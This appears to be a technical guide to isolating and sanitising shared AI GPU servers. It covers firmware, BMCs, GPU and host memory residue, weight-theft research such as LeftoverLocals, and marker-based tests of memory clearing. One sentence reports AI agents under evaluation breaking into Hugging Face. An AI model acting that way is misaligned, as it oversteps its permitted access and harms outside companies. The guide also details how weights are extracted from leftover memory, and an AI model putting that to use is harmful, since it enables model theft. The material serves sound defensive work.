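# Isolating and sanitising shared AI hardware between workloads

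## What an AI server contains and what can carry over between workloads

Companies train, test and run large AI models on servers that each hold several graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. These servers are expensive, so their owners use them for one job after another and sometimes run several jobs on one server at the same time. A server may spend a week training a model, the next day running a safety evaluation and the day after answering customers' queries. Each job can leave things behind, such as data in memory, altered software on a chip or a changed file. Isolation keeps jobs apart while they run, and sanitisation removes one user's data and restores the machine to a known state before the next user arrives.

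A workload is one training run, evaluation or model-serving job, together with the people or software agents that control it. A node is one server in a cluster. A tenant is a customer, team or project that has temporary use of a node, and the operator is the organisation that owns or runs the nodes and assigns them to tenants. A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, so anyone who copies the weights has a copy of the model.

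### The parts of a node

NVIDIA's DGX B300, an eight-GPU server, has a typical layout. Two Intel processors (CPUs) run the operating system and use 2 TB of main memory, expandable to 4 TB. Each GPU has 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which holds model weights during use, for a total of 2.3 TB. NVSwitch chips connect the GPUs over fast NVLink links, so that a model too big for one GPU can run across several. Two drives store the operating system, and eight larger drives, totalling 30.7 TB, serve as a cache, typically for training data and model files.

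Eight network cards connect the node to other nodes at up to 800 gigabits per second each. Storage and management traffic instead goes through two data processing units (DPUs), which are network cards with their own processor and operating system. In a large cluster, these cards and DPUs connect to separate networks. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes one for computation, one for storage, one for everyday administration and an "out-of-band" one that works even when a server's operating system is down.

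A DPU is almost a second server inside the first. According to NVIDIA's installation notes, the software package for its BlueField cards includes boot code, an operating system and network firmware. The cards also have their own flash storage.

The baseboard management controller (BMC) is another small computer in the server. Administrators use it to switch the power, view the screen, load an operating system and update firmware remotely. *Lights Out*, security researcher HD Moore's survey of weaknesses in these controllers, describes a BMC as a separate machine with its own processor, memory, flash, Linux system and user accounts. The BMC starts when mains power arrives, before any software on the host (the main server) has run, and keeps running after the host shuts down. Some models can read and write part of the host's main memory, and the host operating system cannot detect this. A node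 can have more than one BMC. NVIDIA's datasheet for the older DGX H100 lists three, one for the host and one for each DPU.

Almost all of these parts run firmware, which is software stored on a device's own chips that runs before or beneath the operating system. The version table in NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1*, from August 2026, has 21 entries, including the BMC, GPUs, switches, network cards, drives, power supplies and several small logic chips.

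### Hashes, signatures and the IOMMU

An operator can check all this code with two cryptographic tools, hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short number that a standard formula computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. An operator can therefore compare hashes to check whether firmware is exactly the approved version. A digital signature shows who approved it. The vendor computes the signature from the file with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Firmware with a valid signature may still have flaws or be out of date.

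Servers use secure boot and measured boot at start-up. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation*, a guide for operators, explains that secure boot uses signatures to stop unapproved software from loading. Measured boot records a hash of each piece of software as it loads. It doesn't block any software, but the operator can use the hashes to detect a substitution even if someone has stolen a signing key. NVIDIA wants operators to apply both to every processor that runs an operating system, including the BMCs and DPUs.

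GPUs, drives and network cards can read and write main memory directly, without passing each request through the CPU. The IOMMU (input-output memory management unit) checks the address in each of these requests against limits that the system software has set. When a GPU belongs to one virtual machine, the IOMMU confines it to that machine's part of main memory, as the software company Red Hat explains. The IOMMU protects only main memory, so it does not control what one GPU sends another over NVLink or erase the GPU's own memory.

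### What each part keeps

Server makers publish lists of which components retain data without power. Dell's 2021 *Statement of Volatility* for the PowerEdge XE8545, a GPU server, has 46 entries, of which seven lose their contents when the power goes and 39 keep them. Some of the 39 are easy to overlook. The storage controller, for instance, has 8 GB of flash to which it copies its working memory during a power failure, so cutting the power can preserve data that would otherwise be lost. The list leaves out the GPUs, but their memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM, like the server's main memory, and also needs power to hold its contents.

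The table below applies these distinctions to the parts of the DGX B300.

| Part | When the job ends | When someone reinstalls the operating system | When all power goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU caches and registers | Later programs overwrite them | Lost at restart | Lost |
| Main memory | Old contents can stay until something overwrites them | The installer does not clear it; a restart may | Fades |
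| GPU memory (HBM) | Old contents can stay unless the driver or operator clears them | The installer does not clear it; a GPU reset may | Fades |
| Boot drives | Keep everything | Partly overwritten | Keep everything |
| Cache drives | Keep everything | Unchanged unless the operator erases them too | Keep everything |
| Firmware of the motherboard, GPUs, network cards, switches and power supplies | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
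| DPU | Keeps its own system and files | Unchanged | Stops, but its flash keeps everything |
| BMC | Keeps running | Keeps running, with its flash unchanged | Stops, but its flash keeps everything |

DRAM contents fade over a short time after power is removed, and more slowly in the cold, so Dell's statement that volatile parts lose their data "immediately" is a simplification for DRAM.

"Power off" can mean shutting down the host, which leaves the BMC running on standby power, or disconnecting the mains, which stops the BMC too. The difference also matters for repairs. According to NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide*, new firmware for some of the logic chips, and for the chips that check other firmware, takes effect only after someone disconnects and reconnects every power supply. Until then, the old code keeps running even if the new version is already in storage.

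Reinstalling the operating system, the usual way to clean an ordinary computer, overwrites only part of the boot drives. The accompanying restart empties the CPU caches and may clear main memory and GPU memory. The firmware, the DPU and the BMC stay unchanged, as do the cache drives unless the operator erases them too. The BMC is the hardest to clear. In one of Dell's ordinary servers, a small flash chip holds the BMC's boot loader and some of its settings. Dell states that a built-in function removes user data and logs from this chip, but that the user cannot clear it completely.

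### Three carry-overs and four attackers

Three things can carry over from one workload to another, and each does a different kind of harm. Readable residue is data that a finished workload has left in memory or on a drive, such as weights, training data, customers' messages or passwords, and the harm is disclosure. Persistent code is altered software, usually firmware, that keeps running after its author has left and can spy on later workloads or sabotage them. Changed values are numbers or settings that someone has altered without leaving a program behind. For example, a few weights in a cached copy of a model may differ from the original. The model still loads and answers, but some of the answers are wrong, and a search for malicious code finds nothing.

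Which of these an attacker can exploit depends on when and where the attacker has access.

| Attacker | Readable residue | Persistent code | Changed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous tenant | Only through code left behind | Can plant it for later tenants | Can alter files or settings that a later workload reuses |
| Next tenant | Can read what the last workload left | Cannot affect a workload that is over | Cannot affect a workload that is over |
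| Tenant on the machine at the same time | Can look for memory that a neighbour has released, and for leaks through shared parts | Only by reaching a shared driver or shared firmware | May be able to disturb a neighbour's memory |
| Someone with the hardware or its management network | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most tenants use a server after one tenant and before another. They can search for data the previous tenant left behind when their lease starts and plant code to target the next tenant before it ends, so the operator has to guard against both at each handover.

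Research on stolen weights has concentrated on attackers who are present while the model runs. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes three: another tenant or host on the same infrastructure, a foreign GPU on the same high-speed links, and a person with physical access. The evidence is uneven. For physical access, the paper cites Hermes, an earlier experiment that rebuilt a neural network without loss using only the traffic between host and GPU. For the neighbouring host, it cites TunnelS, which copied HBM contents without interrupting the model's work. It is more cautious about the foreign GPU, which it says has "potential visibility" into other GPUs' memory.

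Access to the management network gives nearly as much control over a server as physical access. According to Moore, a single BMC login gives control of the keyboard, boot media and power. NVIDIA therefore advises owners of its H100 and H200 systems to put the BMC port on a dedicated network behind a firewall. An internet-wide scan that Moore presents found 83,659 BMCs answering on the public internet, but that count covers servers of every kind and does not show how many are AI nodes.

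Hardware access can also come through the supply chain. A counterfeit or second-hand component can join the internal bus over which the BMC communicates with network cards, power supplies and GPUs. Moore reports that the parts on this bus do not authenticate to one another.

### How operators share nodes

The oldest and simplest arrangement is bare metal, in which a tenant rents the whole physical server and runs an operating system directly on it. NVIDIA considers this the best node-level isolation because no other tenants share the server and the operator has less access to the tenant's work. It is also the most expensive arrangement, partly because the server must be sanitised between tenants.

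That cleaning has to include firmware, because a bare-metal tenant controls the operating system and can get closer to the firmware than any other tenant. Dell lists the XE8545's main boot flash as not writable by programs during normal operation. But administrators can update a DGX B300's firmware from the host operating system as well as over the management network. NVIDIA's instructions call for a BMC password, but Moore found that on some controllers, including HPE's and those running the open-source OpenBMC firmware, an administrator on the host can manage the BMC without one. In 2019 the security company Eclypsium coined the name Cloudborne for the risk that one bare-metal customer's changes to the BMC carry over to the next customer.

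With virtual machines, a control program called a hypervisor divides the server into several simulated computers, each with its own operating system. The hypervisor controls access to the hardware, which makes it harder for tenants to reach firmware, but tenants depend on it to keep them apart. NVIDIA calls a node with several tenants "inherently less secure" than one with a single tenant and recommends one tenant per node where possible. Containers are lighter than virtual machines and separate programs that share one operating-system kernel. NVIDIA warns that this separation may be less robust than a hypervisor's.

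An operator can give a tenant whole GPUs, divide a GPU into hardware partitions, or let workloads take turns on one GPU. Red Hat considers whole GPUs the strongest isolation and says that taking turns cannot guarantee full separation. Even whole GPUs are not enough by themselves, because GPUs in one server may share links by default. The operator also has to partition the links and make sure that the scheduling software follows those partitions.

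Workloads may need to be isolated from each other even within one laboratory, where the previous tenant may be a colleague's experiment or an AI agent rather than a hostile customer. Sharing of this kind often does not formally count as multi-tenant. NVIDIA, for example, designs its DGX SuperPOD clusters for a "single-tenant, multi-user" environment, meaning one organisation with many users. But a laboratory may not want every team to have the weights of its newest model, and an outside evaluator may need to question a model without being able to copy it. Evaluators also need to keep some information, such as the test answers, from the model. The workload itself may have to be treated as untrusted, because in July 2026 OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as OpenAI reported the following month.

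### How much there is to steal

A model with one trillion parameters takes up 2 TB if each parameter is stored in two bytes, or 1 TB if each is stored in one.

The H100 node has 640 GB of GPU memory, less than a third of the model's size, so the model needs four such nodes. The H200 has 141 GB per GPU according to Dell's *PowerEdge XE9680L* specification, so an eight-GPU node holds 1,128 GB and two nodes are enough. A DGX B300 can hold the entire model, with 250 GB on each GPU if split evenly and 38 GB left for queries in progress. Dell's *PowerEdge XE9780* specification lists 270 GB per B300, which would leave only 20 GB. Eight of NVIDIA's next-generation Rubin GPUs have a similar total capacity, 2.3 TB, according to NVIDIA's datasheet. Larger memory makes sanitisation failures more serious, because a badly cleaned B300 node could expose all of such a model, compared with about a third for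 an H100 node.

Size also limits where a copy can remain. The cache drives of a DGX B300 have room for 15 copies of the 2 TB model, and main memory at its standard size has room for about one. The largest BMC flash chip in Dell's list, at 8 GB, could hold 0.4 per cent of the weights. A whole model could therefore remain only in memory or on drives, but the small firmware chips still matter because they can hold code and passwords. A thief also has to get the data out. At full speed, 2 TB would take 20 seconds through one of the 800-gigabit cards and nearly four and a half hours through the BMC's one-gigabit port.

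A fragment of a model's weights is much less useful than its share of the bytes suggests. A language model passes its input through all of its layers in turn. Operators may give each GPU a few complete layers or a slice of every layer, but either way one GPU's share can't produce an answer by itself. Someone with an eighth of the weights would have to train the rest, though further training might repair a copy with only small gaps. Jain and colleagues point out that fragments can also be combined, because an operator serving a model keeps the same weights in memory for long periods and on many machines.

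The order of data in memory matters as well as the amount. Common serving software, including PyTorch and vLLM, places weights in large unbroken blocks and in a predictable sequence. Jain and colleagues argue that raw memory contents are therefore enough to work out where each layer begins, even without the software's own records. They propose scattering and shuffling the pieces so that a raw copy is jumbled. They present this as a way to make theft harder and do not claim that it keeps the weights secret. It fails against anyone who controls the host operating system or can read the record of where the pieces are. Confidential computing, which runs a workload in a hardware-protected environment that the operator's own software cannot access, addresses some of the same attackers by controlling access.

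None of this protects short secrets. A password, a customer's message or the answer key to an evaluation may take up only a few kilobytes, so a small piece of uncleared memory can hold all of it.

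## Data left in GPU memory

A GPU spreads a workload's data over several kinds of memory, from small stores beside its arithmetic circuits to hundreds of gigabytes of HBM. The compiler, the program, the driver (the software through which programs use the GPU) and the hardware each control part of this memory. In the earliest experiments, none of them reliably cleared the data a finished program left behind.

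### The memory levels and who can clear them

A GPU consists of many small processors, called compute units, that work in parallel. A program that runs on them is called a kernel, a term unrelated to the kernel of an operating system. GPU kernels are usually short, and answering a query with a language model involves running a long series of them, for example one matrix multiplication for each layer.

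Each thread of a kernel keeps the numbers it is working on in registers. The threads on one compute unit also share a small, fast store, typically 16 to 64 KB, called local memory (NVIDIA calls it shared memory). Programs copy values there that they need repeatedly, such as a block of weights. Caches hold copies of recently used data, and everything else is in the GPU's main memory, which researchers call global memory. This is HBM in data-centre GPUs and other kinds of DRAM in older and cheaper cards. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024) lists 256 KB of first-level cache, 50 MB of second-level cache and 80 GB of global memory for NVIDIA's H100.

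| Memory | Who decides what goes there | Who can clear it |
|---|---|---|
| Registers | The compiler | The driver or the hardware; a program has no simple way to reach them all |
| Local memory | The program | The program before its kernel ends, or the driver or hardware between kernels |
| Caches | The hardware | The hardware or the driver |
| Global memory (HBM) | The program requests space and the driver assigns it | The program before it frees the space, the driver when the space changes hands, or the hypervisor or operator between tenants |

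When a program frees a block of global memory, the driver marks the space as available, but the old values stay there until something overwrites them. In *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016) point out that the operating system guarantees that a program reading newly assigned memory in a server's main memory finds only zeros. The GPUs they studied had no such guarantee. According to *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs* by Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues (2018), vendors also did not document how they handled freed memory.

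A program can overwrite its own data before freeing the memory, but this defence is unreliable. A survey by Mittal and colleagues reports that GPUs do not let users erase some of the memory that holds a kernel's code and constants. A program that crashes also never reaches its clean-up step. One proposal in the survey is to keep a second process on the GPU that erases the data if the first one crashes.

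### Early experiments

In *CUDA Leaks* (2013), Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani tested NVIDIA cards with pairs of programs, one honest and one malicious. The malicious program recovered everything the honest one had left in global memory if it requested the same amount of space. It could also read all of local memory, but only while the honest program was still running, because local memory was already zero by the time that program exited.

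The register experiment revealed a worse fault. When a kernel needs more registers than the chip has, the overflow goes into global memory. On one generation of cards, the driver placed it in space that another program was still using. Two runs leaked 64 KB. Clearing freed memory would not have stopped this, because the other program had not freed anything.

Maurice, Neumann and colleagues (2014) examined which events remove old data in *Confidentiality Issues on a GPU in a Virtualized Environment*. One program wrote recognisable strings into the global memory of an NVIDIA GPU and then freed the space. A second program searched for the strings after a change of user, a restart or some other event. The results depended largely on whether error-correcting code (ECC) was on. ECC stores extra check bits with the data so that the hardware can repair a flipped bit.

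| Event between writing and searching | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| Change of user | Data survived | Data survived if the driver stayed loaded |
| Soft reboot (restart without cutting power) | Data survived | Data gone |
| GPU reset | Data survived | Data gone |
| New virtual machine in place of the old one | Data survived | Data gone |
| Hard reboot (power off and on) | Data gone | Data gone |

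Maurice and colleagues concluded that when the driver loaded with ECC on, it cleared the memory to make ECC work, not for security. The likely reason is that leftover contents have no valid check bits, so the driver has to write to the whole memory before ECC can protect it. With ECC off, even a GPU reset left the old data readable.

The protection ECC gave was accidental, and ordinary settings could remove it. NVIDIA's "persistence mode" keeps the driver loaded between jobs to save start-up time, and with this mode on, data survived a change of user even with ECC on. A customer could also turn ECC off to free the 12.5 per cent of memory that its check bits used. Amazon's GPU servers had ECC on and persistence mode off by default. Amazon told the researchers that it was also addressing the problem before it assigned a server to a new customer. They could not verify this because they could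 not be sure of getting the same physical machine twice.

An attacker who finds leftover bytes may not be able to interpret them. Earlier researchers had mostly used statistical patterns in the leftover data to infer facts about a victim, such as which websites from a list the victim had visited. Zhou and colleagues recovered the content itself, using an ordinary user account and AMD and NVIDIA cards with 512 MB to 1 GB of memory. Their program filled the free memory with one fixed value, waited for another application to close and then examined the blocks that had changed. It detected images by checking whether neighbouring rows of pixels were similar.

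The program recovered all 29 test photographs on a single machine. It recovered 25 of them completely and two partially when one virtual machine replaced another on the same GPU. It also recovered 113 image fragments from a Gmail session in Chrome, including the user's email address and parts of the inbox.

### LeftoverLocals

The experiments up to 2018 used cards that are now long outdated, and most examined global memory. In January 2024 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a leak in local memory on much newer GPUs. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) describes a test for the leak and an attack on a language model.

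The test uses two programs, a writer and a listener. The writer repeatedly fills all the GPU's local memory with a known value, such as 123. The listener reads local memory without first writing to it and looks for that value. GPUs generally finish one kernel before starting the next, so the listener's kernel can run straight after the writer's. If the listener finds the value, the GPU has leaked data between the programs. Data leaked between users and between containers, and the listener usually needed no special privileges.

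Sorensen and Khlaaf tested devices from seven vendors, with these results as of early 2024:

| Vendor | Result | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leak found | Still investigating mitigations |
| Apple | Leak found | Fixed in A17 and M3 chips; a MacBook Air with an M2 still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Leak found | Firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak in their test, but Google found one on other devices | Fix released in December 2023 |
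| NVIDIA | Only zeros found | Stated that its devices were not affected |
| Arm | Some other values found, but never the writer's | Stated that the values came from no other process |
| Intel | Only zeros found | No reply |

The researchers speculate that NVIDIA's devices passed because the earlier research, which had concentrated on NVIDIA, alerted the company to such leaks.

The amount that leaks depends on how much local memory the GPU has. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop graphics card, has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, so one call to the listener can copy about 5.5 MB. The test model had seven billion parameters in 33 layers. At 5.5 MB per layer, that is about 181 MB per query, the figure Sorensen and Khlaaf give.

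Those 181 MB contain only a small part of the model, which takes up several gigabytes. For each layer, the attacker got about 2.5 MB of weights and about 2.5 MB of the layer's inputs. The researchers judged that the roughly 80 MB of weights collected over all the layers were enough to identify which publicly available model the victim was running. The attacker could then download the rest of the weights. The input to the final layer was only 4 KB, so all of it fitted into local memory. With that input and the public weights, the attacker could repeat the final calculation and obtain the next piece of the answer. Repeating this reproduced the victim's chat responses with a few missing, duplicate or wrong words.

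The attack worked under favourable conditions. The researchers replaced one of the serving software's calculation routines with their own, which handled local memory in a more standard way. The victim also had to be using a public model. If the model were a laboratory's secret one, an attacker would still see fragments of weights and intermediate values but could not repeat the final calculation without the missing weights.

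The attacker also has to run kernels while the victim is working. A tenant who arrives later could find at most what the last kernel left behind, so LeftoverLocals mainly threatens GPUs that several workloads share at once. Sorensen and Khlaaf thought many cloud services were probably safe, because providers rarely share GPUs this way, but could not confirm it.

A calculation and the wipe that clears its local memory have to run as one step that no other kernel can interrupt. An open-source driver for AMD GPUs already launched a separate kernel to wipe local memory after each calculation, but a listener waiting in the queue could run between the two and read the data first. Programmers can combine the two steps by adding the wipe to the end of their own kernels, but the compiler may remove it because nothing later in the kernel uses the cleared values. Much of the relevant code is also in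 libraries that users rarely inspect.

AMD chose a different remedy. Its security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, describes a new operating mode that stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them. The mode is off unless an administrator enables it. AMD expects it to slow down servers that would otherwise run several processes at once, by an amount that depends on the number of processes. It expects a smaller slowdown from clearing the registers.

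The bulletin also covers AMD's data-centre GPUs, although Sorensen and Khlaaf found the leak on consumer devices. For the MI300X, AMD released a driver update in May 2024 that separates virtual machines. Separating processes within one machine requires version 6.2.4 of ROCm, AMD's software for GPU computing. The equivalent update for virtual machines on the older MI210 came only in June 2025. Operators who have installed every update may still be exposed if the mode is not turned on. AMD mentions clearing registers but not local memory, where the flaw lies, so it is worth running the writer and listener again after enabling the mode.

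### Residue found since LeftoverLocals

Registers can leak data in the same way as local memory. *Whispering Pixels*, from research at the Technical University of Berlin, describes reading leftover image data from registers that a program has not yet written to. AMD responded with a bulletin, *Uninitialized GPU Register Access*. Its remedy is the same optional mode, which the bulletin still listed as off by default in February 2026.

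In February 2025 AMD disclosed that its Linux drivers did not sufficiently clear global memory, so a malicious process could read what another had left on the same GPU. Researchers had demonstrated much the same fault on NVIDIA cards in 2013. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure* rates the AMD flaw 6.5 out of 10 for severity and lists it as fixed from version 6.10 of the Linux kernel. AMD lists its Instinct data-centre GPUs, from the MI100 to the MI300X, as unaffected and does not believe that products using ROCm are vulnerable. For a few other data-centre cards, it tells customers to contact its engineers.

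In an August bulletin, AMD (2025) reported that an attacker might read leftover data belonging to a driver in its products' trusted execution environment, a protected area for sensitive code. AMD rated the severity low, at 2.8.

### Clearing a GPU between tenants

The driver can clear global memory by writing zeros, either when a program frees space or when another program requests it. Clearing on request protects against anyone who obtains memory through the driver. But the old values remain until that request, and an attacker with administrator rights may be able to read them by bypassing the driver. Maurice and colleagues consider it better against such an attacker to clear the space as soon as the program frees it.

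Turning ECC on and then resetting the GPU also cleared the memory on the NVIDIA cards that Maurice and colleagues tested in 2014. The same reset left all the data in place when ECC was off, and current drivers may behave differently, so an operator cannot assume that a reset clears the memory of a current GPU. The zeros that Sorensen and Khlaaf found on a newer NVIDIA card were in local memory, so they do not show whether NVIDIA's drivers clear HBM. Cutting the power cleared the memory in every 2014 test that included it, but it takes the whole server out of service for a while.

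Operators still need to clear GPU memory between tenants when they partition a GPU. Wang and Oswald explain that NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each partition its own compute units, cache and memory. This keeps tenants apart while the partitions exist. But once the operator deletes a partition and assigns its memory to someone else, the new tenant can find the previous tenant's data there, just as on a whole GPU.

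Overwriting all of HBM need not take long. The shortest possible time is the capacity divided by the bandwidth, the rate at which the memory accepts data:

minimum time = capacity ÷ bandwidth

Overwriting a B300's 288 GB of memory once takes at least 0.036 seconds (288 GB ÷ 8,000 GB per second), assuming a bandwidth of 8 TB per second, a typical nominal figure for this generation of GPU. Reading everything back to check it takes at least as long again. The eight GPUs in a server can do this at the same time, so the minimum for the whole server is the same.

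Real programs are slower. Zhou and colleagues needed 0.35 seconds to fill the memory of a 1 GB NVIDIA card, or about 3 GB per second. At that rate a B300 would take around 100 seconds. That is still short compared with a rental lasting days, so the time needed is a poor reason to skip clearing memory between tenants. The time matters more when the driver clears memory every time a program requests some, because memory bandwidth often limits a GPU program's speed.

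The calculation assumes that the GPU writes to every cell. Zhou and colleagues note that some GPUs automatically compress data in memory. Such a GPU might record a long run of zeros without overwriting every old value. Filling the memory with random numbers avoids this because they do not compress.

### Testing with marker values

An operator can test the clearing procedure by acting as both tenants. As the outgoing tenant, the operator fills as much memory as possible with a known marker and then frees it. After the normal handover, the operator returns as the new tenant and searches the memory for the marker before writing anything to it. If any copy of the marker remains, the procedure has failed.

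The marker should be a long random number, different for each test, combined with a position number that shows where it came from. Simple values can be mistaken for other data. Zhou and colleagues filled memory with the largest possible byte value, which is also the value of a white pixel, so they could not always distinguish untouched memory from parts of an image. On Arm's GPUs, Sorensen and Khlaaf found nonzero values, and only the absence of their marker suggested that these were not a leak.

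The operator also needs a control run without the clearing step, which should find the markers. If the control run doesn't find them, a clean result after clearing is weak evidence that the clearing worked, because something else may have removed or hidden them. Ordinary use can do this, as when two of Zhou's 29 images disappeared between virtual machines although nobody had tried to erase them. The operator should then repeat the test with each driver version and ECC setting in use, with persistence mode on and off, and after a deliberate crash.

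Testing for leaks that depend on timing takes many attempts. If a listener catches leftover data in a fraction *p* of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing nothing in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a leak that appears once in 100 attempts, this chance falls below 5 per cent only after about 300 attempts. A test of ten attempts would miss such a leak about nine times out of ten.

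Clean results, however many, cover only the memory that the test can reach. Maurice and colleagues ran a program that requested and overwrote as much GPU memory as it could. They then copied the entire memory without going through the driver and found data that the program had missed, because the driver had not assigned the program all the space. A marker test that goes through the driver can miss data for the same reason. It also cannot show whether the driver cleared memory when the old tenant left or only when the test requested it. Nor can it detect altered firmware, or information that another tenant obtained through timing while the data was still in use.

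Copying all of the GPU's memory from below the driver would find more leftover data, but this is not always possible. The method Maurice and colleagues used required administrator rights and control of the physical machine. Inside a virtual machine, it returned meaningless values because the hypervisor did not give them direct access to the necessary hardware settings.

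## Erasing host memory and drives, and proving the erasure

Clearing a GPU's memory removes only the GPU's copy of the data. An AI job also leaves copies in main memory, on the node's drives and on other machines in the cluster. Standards exist for erasing these older kinds of storage, but the usual evidence that an erasure worked is a message from the device itself.

### Copies outside the GPU

Training software regularly saves checkpoints, which are snapshots from which it can resume after a failure. A checkpoint holds the model's weights and usually some extra numbers that the training method keeps for each weight. With one common method, a checkpoint takes 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 TB for a model with one trillion parameters. The cache drives of a DGX B300 can hold two checkpoints of that size.

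A model that answers queries keeps intermediate values for the conversation so far, called the attention cache, to avoid recomputing them for every new word. When the HBM is full, the serving software can move this cache to main memory or a drive. The operating system may also move the contents of main memory to a drive when space runs short (swap), or save a failed program's memory for later diagnosis (a crash dump).

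| Copy | What it can reveal | Usual location | Removed by wiping the node's drives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | All the weights | Cache drives and shared storage | Only the local copy |
| Dataset cache | Training data | Cache drives | Yes |
| Offloaded attention cache | Customers' conversations | Main memory and cache drives | Only the part on the drives |
| Swap | Anything that was in main memory | Boot or cache drives | Yes |
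| Crash dump | Passwords, encryption keys, parts of a model | Boot drives, sometimes a central server | Only the local copy |
| Logs | Queries, file names, access tokens | Boot drives and a central log server | Only the local copy |
| Shared file system | Checkpoints, datasets and old versions of both | Separate storage servers and their backups | No |
| Switch drive | Network settings, logs, administrators' passwords | The cluster's network switches | No |

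Tenants may not know that swap files and crash dumps exist, so an operator cannot rely on tenants to delete everything before they leave. Even a perfect wipe of the node does not remove a checkpoint that is also stored in a backup.

### Why main memory outlasts a restart

DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks, so the memory hardware rewrites every cell at intervals of milliseconds. Manufacturers choose such a short interval to make errors extremely rare, but most cells can hold their charge for much longer.

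Halderman, Schoen and colleagues (2008), in *Lest We Remember*, measured how long memory keeps its data after power is cut, using six computers made between 1999 and 2007. They filled areas of memory with a random-looking pattern, cut the power for a set time and counted the wrong bits. When the data has completely faded, about half the bits are wrong, the same as guessing.

At normal operating temperature, the memory that faded fastest lost everything in about 2.5 seconds, and the slowest took 35 seconds on average. Cooling the chips to about −50 °C with upside-down cans of air duster greatly slowed the loss. After 40 seconds, one laptop's memory had faded completely at normal temperature, but only 0.025 per cent of its bits were wrong when it was chilled. Another module lost 0.17 per cent of its data after an hour in liquid nitrogen.

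An attacker can recover an encryption key from an imperfect copy of memory. Encryption software often keeps other values there that it calculated from the key, and these help to correct errors. Halderman and colleagues could reconstruct nearly any 128-bit key for AES, a standard encryption method, within a few seconds even when 10 per cent of the bits were wrong.

Newer memory tended to fade faster in these experiments, so the exact times may not apply to current servers, which use later generations of DRAM. But an ordinary restart doesn't cut the power, so the memory doesn't fade, and the start-up firmware on the tested computers typically overwrote only a few megabytes of it.

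The exceptions were machines that support ECC, mainly servers and high-end desktops. Their firmware cleared the memory at start-up, with no option to skip it. As on the GPUs that Maurice and colleagues tested, this clearing is a side effect of error correction. AI servers generally use ECC memory, so a restart probably clears it, though the operator should still test this. Clearing at start-up does not protect the data from someone who moves the memory modules to a computer that does not clear them.

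How much the operator needs to erase host memory between tenants depends on how they share the node. If tenants run in containers, the operating system zeroes newly assigned memory, which protects them from each other's old data. But a bare-metal tenant brings a new operating system and can read any data still in memory after the restart.

### The memory-overwrite request

Computer makers have a standard way to make firmware clear main memory. It uses UEFI, the interface through which firmware and an operating system communicate. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Reset Attack Mitigation Specification* (2024), a draft of version 1.2 for public review, describes a single bit in permanent storage called the memory-overwrite request. It works as follows:

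1. The program that loads the operating system sets the bit to 1 before it puts any secrets in memory.
2. The bit stays at 1 while the operating system runs.
3. In an orderly shutdown, the operating system erases its secrets and sets the bit to 0.
4. If the machine restarts without an orderly shutdown, the firmware finds the bit still at 1. It overwrites all of main memory and the processor caches before it runs any other company's code.
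5. The firmware then sets the bit to 0 and continues starting up.

On machines with a TPM, a small security chip, the firmware must also clear the memory if the bit is missing or its storage appears damaged. This makes it harder to prevent clearing by tampering with the bit.

The Trusted Computing Group designed the memory-clearing request to protect a stolen computer that the thief forces to restart, so it is poorly suited to a change of tenant. Tenants normally shut down in an orderly way, and the operating system then cancels the request, so the firmware does not have to clear anything. Any secrets that the tenant's operating system failed to erase stay in memory. The group accepts that the scheme is useless if the operating system cannot defend itself.

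An operator can avoid this by starting its own small system after the tenant leaves, setting the bit, and restarting without cancelling the request. A second setting stops the firmware from cancelling the request automatically when it detects an orderly shutdown. The operator should install firmware updates in a separate restart, because clearing the memory also destroys any update waiting in it.

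The operating system can also lock the bit so that other software cannot change it. The lock either lasts until the next restart or can be opened earlier with an eight-byte key, but one wrong key keeps the bit locked until the restart. Microsoft's hardware rules require this lock on all new systems. Microsoft added the option to unlock because clearing memory slows start-up, especially on machines with a lot of it. If firmware can write 100 GB per second, clearing the 2 TB in a DGX B300 takes 20 seconds. At 10 GB per second, it takes more than three minutes. The lower speed is possible if the firmware starts clearing before it has set the memory up to run at full speed.

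Support for the request varies. A patch on Linaro's site adds it to Linux as an optional build setting. TianoCore, a project that publishes model firmware for computer makers to adapt, drafted an advisory, *Honoring Memory Only Reset Control and correct MOR spec implementation*, about its own code. For several years that code had not stopped software from deleting the setting, a protection that the original specification allowed for. The UEFI Forum's *TCG Platform Reset Attack Mitigation* tests start by checking that the setting exists after a restart, but only a search of the memory for old data can confirm that the firmware cleared it. The operator can use the same random markers as for GPU memory and search for them with a very small program, which overwrites little memory when it loads.

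Removing power works even if the firmware ignores the request. It also clears memory that the request does not cover, such as the HBM and the working memory of the DPUs and BMC, if someone disconnects the mains. The power should stay off for minutes rather than seconds, because one of Halderman's machines had only 41 per cent of its bits wrong after a minute and reached 50 per cent by the five-minute measurement.

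### Why overwriting a solid-state drive misses data

Writing new data to an address on a magnetic hard disk generally replaces the old data. Solid-state drives (SSDs) store data in flash memory, which they write in small pages but can only erase in blocks of many pages (64 to 256 in typical drives of around 2010). To change one page, the drive writes the new version somewhere else and updates an internal map. The old version stays in the flash until the drive erases its block, although the computer can no longer reach it through normal commands.

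Drives contain more flash than their advertised capacity and use the extra to replace worn-out cells and spread wear evenly. The computer cannot control which cells store its data, so a program that overwrites every visible address may still miss some cells.

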